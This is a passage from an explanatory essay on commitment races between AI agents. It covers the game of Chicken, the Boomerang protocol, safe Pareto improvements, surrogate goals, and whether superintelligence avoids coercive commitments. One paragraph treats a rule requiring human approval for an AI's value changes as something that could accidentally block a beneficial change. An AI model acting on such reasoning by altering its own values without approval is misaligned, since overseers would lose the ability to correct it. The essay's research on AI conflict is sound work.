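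In the reader's version of Chicken, Alice and Bob write programs to play for them. The programs first try to agree on a result that is good for both. If this fails, Alice's program limits Bob's expected payoff to slightly less than he would get under what she considers a good agreement, and does as well as it can for Alice within that limit. Bob's program does the same to Alice, based on what he considers a good agreement. Bob can then safely study Alice's program, and he does best by cooperating with it. This applies Yudkowsky's method to the choice of a whole decision rule, so like that method, it is wasteful when Alice and Bob disagree about what a good agreement is.

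Soto thought that if no information can harm an agent, then the agent can never gain by committing itself in advance. He was fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent meets this condition, though he didn't prove it. He considered complete updatelessness a bad idea because the agent would remain bound to its initial beliefs, as the politician was to her estimate at 25.

The reader then distinguished designing a single agent with a good prior from finding a method that works for every prior. Soto agreed that no method can work for every prior, since some priors lead an agent further from the truth the more it observes. He also granted that it may be safe to learn most of what matters for cooperation with priors like ours.

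Completely updateless agents also gamble heavily on their priors. If Ann is right that only one driver in 20 will never swerve, she has about a 36% chance of avoiding a crash in 20 games. Soto compares such agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and tend to go broke sooner than cautious bettors. Agents that always adapt avoid crashes, but they may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. Soto didn't know which kind of agent would last longer.

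### Commitments that bind after a delay

A protocol called Boomerang would reduce the need for such gambles by making everyone wait before a commitment becomes binding. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. The basic rules are:

1. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, such as a minute.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment. It reveals this decision only after the deadline, and anyone who learns it earlier can cancel the commitment.
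3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own deadline is later.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken for higher stakes, where a player gains 10 for driving on alone, loses 20 for swerving and loses 100 for crashing. Alice publishes a commitment to drive on. A second later, Bob publishes the same commitment before seeing hers. Without a delay, they would crash. Under Boomerang, Bob can submit the decision "cancel mine if Alice keeps hers". If Alice keeps hers, he swerves and loses 20.

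Let *s* be Bob's credence that Alice will cancel. His conditional decision is worth 10*s* − 20(1 − *s*), while keeping his commitment regardless is worth 10*s* − 100(1 − *s*). The conditional decision is therefore better unless he is certain she will cancel, as long as his choice can't affect hers. The seal is supposed to ensure this by stopping him from showing her that he will never back down. But if Alice can predict him accurately, she doesn't need to see his sealed decision, and she may cancel if she expects him to keep his commitment whatever she does. Bob then has a reason to be stubborn again, so the protocol works best for agents who can't predict each other well.

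Another rule lets Alice and Bob improve on a hasty result. Bob may let Alice make her decision depend on a new commitment from him, even if the deadline for that commitment comes after hers. For example, he could offer to stop his car, publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 unit. Alice would then gain 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20.

The proposal lists several weaknesses. An agent might ignore the order of commitments to build a reputation for ruthlessness, or announce its decision in public and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it under seal. Agents could also make their commitments elsewhere, so the system would need enough users to make that inconvenient. The proposal describes this as the hardest part.

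### Making conflict less costly

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent disastrous conflicts between AI systems, published an agenda for research on a different approach. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes changes to the way agents bargain that would make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. If *p* stands for the agents' original strategies and *f*(*p*) for the changed ones, the formal condition for a safe Pareto improvement is

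uᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ uᵢ(*p*)

for every agent *i* and every *p* in the range considered. It therefore allows for cases in which the change makes no difference, for instance because the agents would have reached an agreement anyway.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. But the agents could make the same demands while agreeing that, if negotiations failed, each would try to take control without using the device. Both would be better off, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair share. Agents could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

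Another method, called a surrogate goal, gives threateners something harmless to threaten. Suppose the politician hires a representative who cares as much about a worthless vase as about her secret, and who is just as likely to give in to a threat against either. If smashing the vase is slightly easier for blackmailers than publishing the secret, they will threaten the vase. They get paid as often as before, but when the representative refuses, the politician loses only the vase. This wouldn't help against a blackmailer who had already bound himself to publish the secret.

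These methods are safe for any given set of demands, but they may also lead agents to demand more. In the dispute over land between A and B, A could settle for 50 units, or claim 66.7 and risk losing 100 in a war with someone who followed the Nash rule. If 15% of agents follow that rule, claiming 66.7 is worth 0.85 × 66.7 − 0.15 × 100 = 41.7, so A settles for 50. If a simulated war would cost each side only 10, claiming 66.7 is worth 55.2, so A claims it. If B follows the Nash rule, it then loses 10 in a simulated war when it would otherwise have had 50 units. If B foresees this, it won't agree to simulate wars with A.

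DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure B. Participation independence requires A to make the same demands as it would if B had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that B would not take part. Suppose A claims 66.7 from everyone because it expects most of them to agree to simulated wars. A then meets the first condition but not the second, because it would have claimed only 50 if it had known that B would fight a real war. DiGiovanni thinks it is an open question which condition agents would need.

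Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over. DiGiovanni says he and his colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents can avoid these problems and will each prefer to take part. The agents have to choose their commitments independently and be able to check how others would have responded to different commitments. They must also believe that agents who opt out won't bargain harder against those who take part. So agents may need particular beliefs to adopt a safe Pareto improvement, even though it benefits everyone whatever they believe.

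DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, though he worries that people might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### Would highly capable agents find this easy?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to rush its commitments. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before looking at the other agent's commitment and doesn't use so much computing power that the other can no longer simulate it. A simple agent might commit sooner, but the post argues that such agents are either too stupid to matter or created by more intelligent agents, who are the real parties to the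 bargain.

Since two agents might still make incompatible commitments, the post suggests making the penalty depend on how far their demands overlap. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty reduces the other agent's share, which increases the penalty that agent imposes in return, until both have 47%. If *d* is above 50 and both demand *d*% under this kind of rule, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent.

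| Each agent demands | Each ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty is small if the agents almost agree. According to the post, superintelligent agents are likely to guess each other's demands well, but Soto doubts this kind of agreement in prior beliefs.

The post's author soon had doubts too, and by 13 April 2025 gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The worry was that an agent might be unable to plan its commitment without imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. A commitment to refuse unfair demands could make an exception for opponents who bound themselves before they knew about the exception. Giving in to these opponents seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged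 them. But if agents make such exceptions, those who bind themselves in ignorance do better than those who think first, and the race may start again.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* had defended refusal much as Samin did for agents that turn themselves into boulders. The commenter argued that refusing a "rock" that can't negotiate punishes the earlier decision to become one, and that if many rocks have this origin and hide it, people will become suspicious of all rocks and the trick will stop working. The author thought this might explain better than the original argument why commitment races would end fairly, but had become less certain that they would end that way.

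Soto has a more general reason to doubt that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of themselves. Similarly, more intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but they will also face opponents who are better at exploiting them. Soto thought there was a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent agents would easily avoid commitment races.

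Kokotajlo was more optimistic in a discussion with Dai, though he still considered the risk unacceptably high. He pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He expected AI systems to cooperate better than people do. Dai replied that people are bad at resisting threats, and that AI systems which learn from them or defer to them may be no better. Governments can suppress kidnapping because they are much stronger than kidnappers, but when two equally powerful agents threaten each other, there may be no stronger party to stop them.
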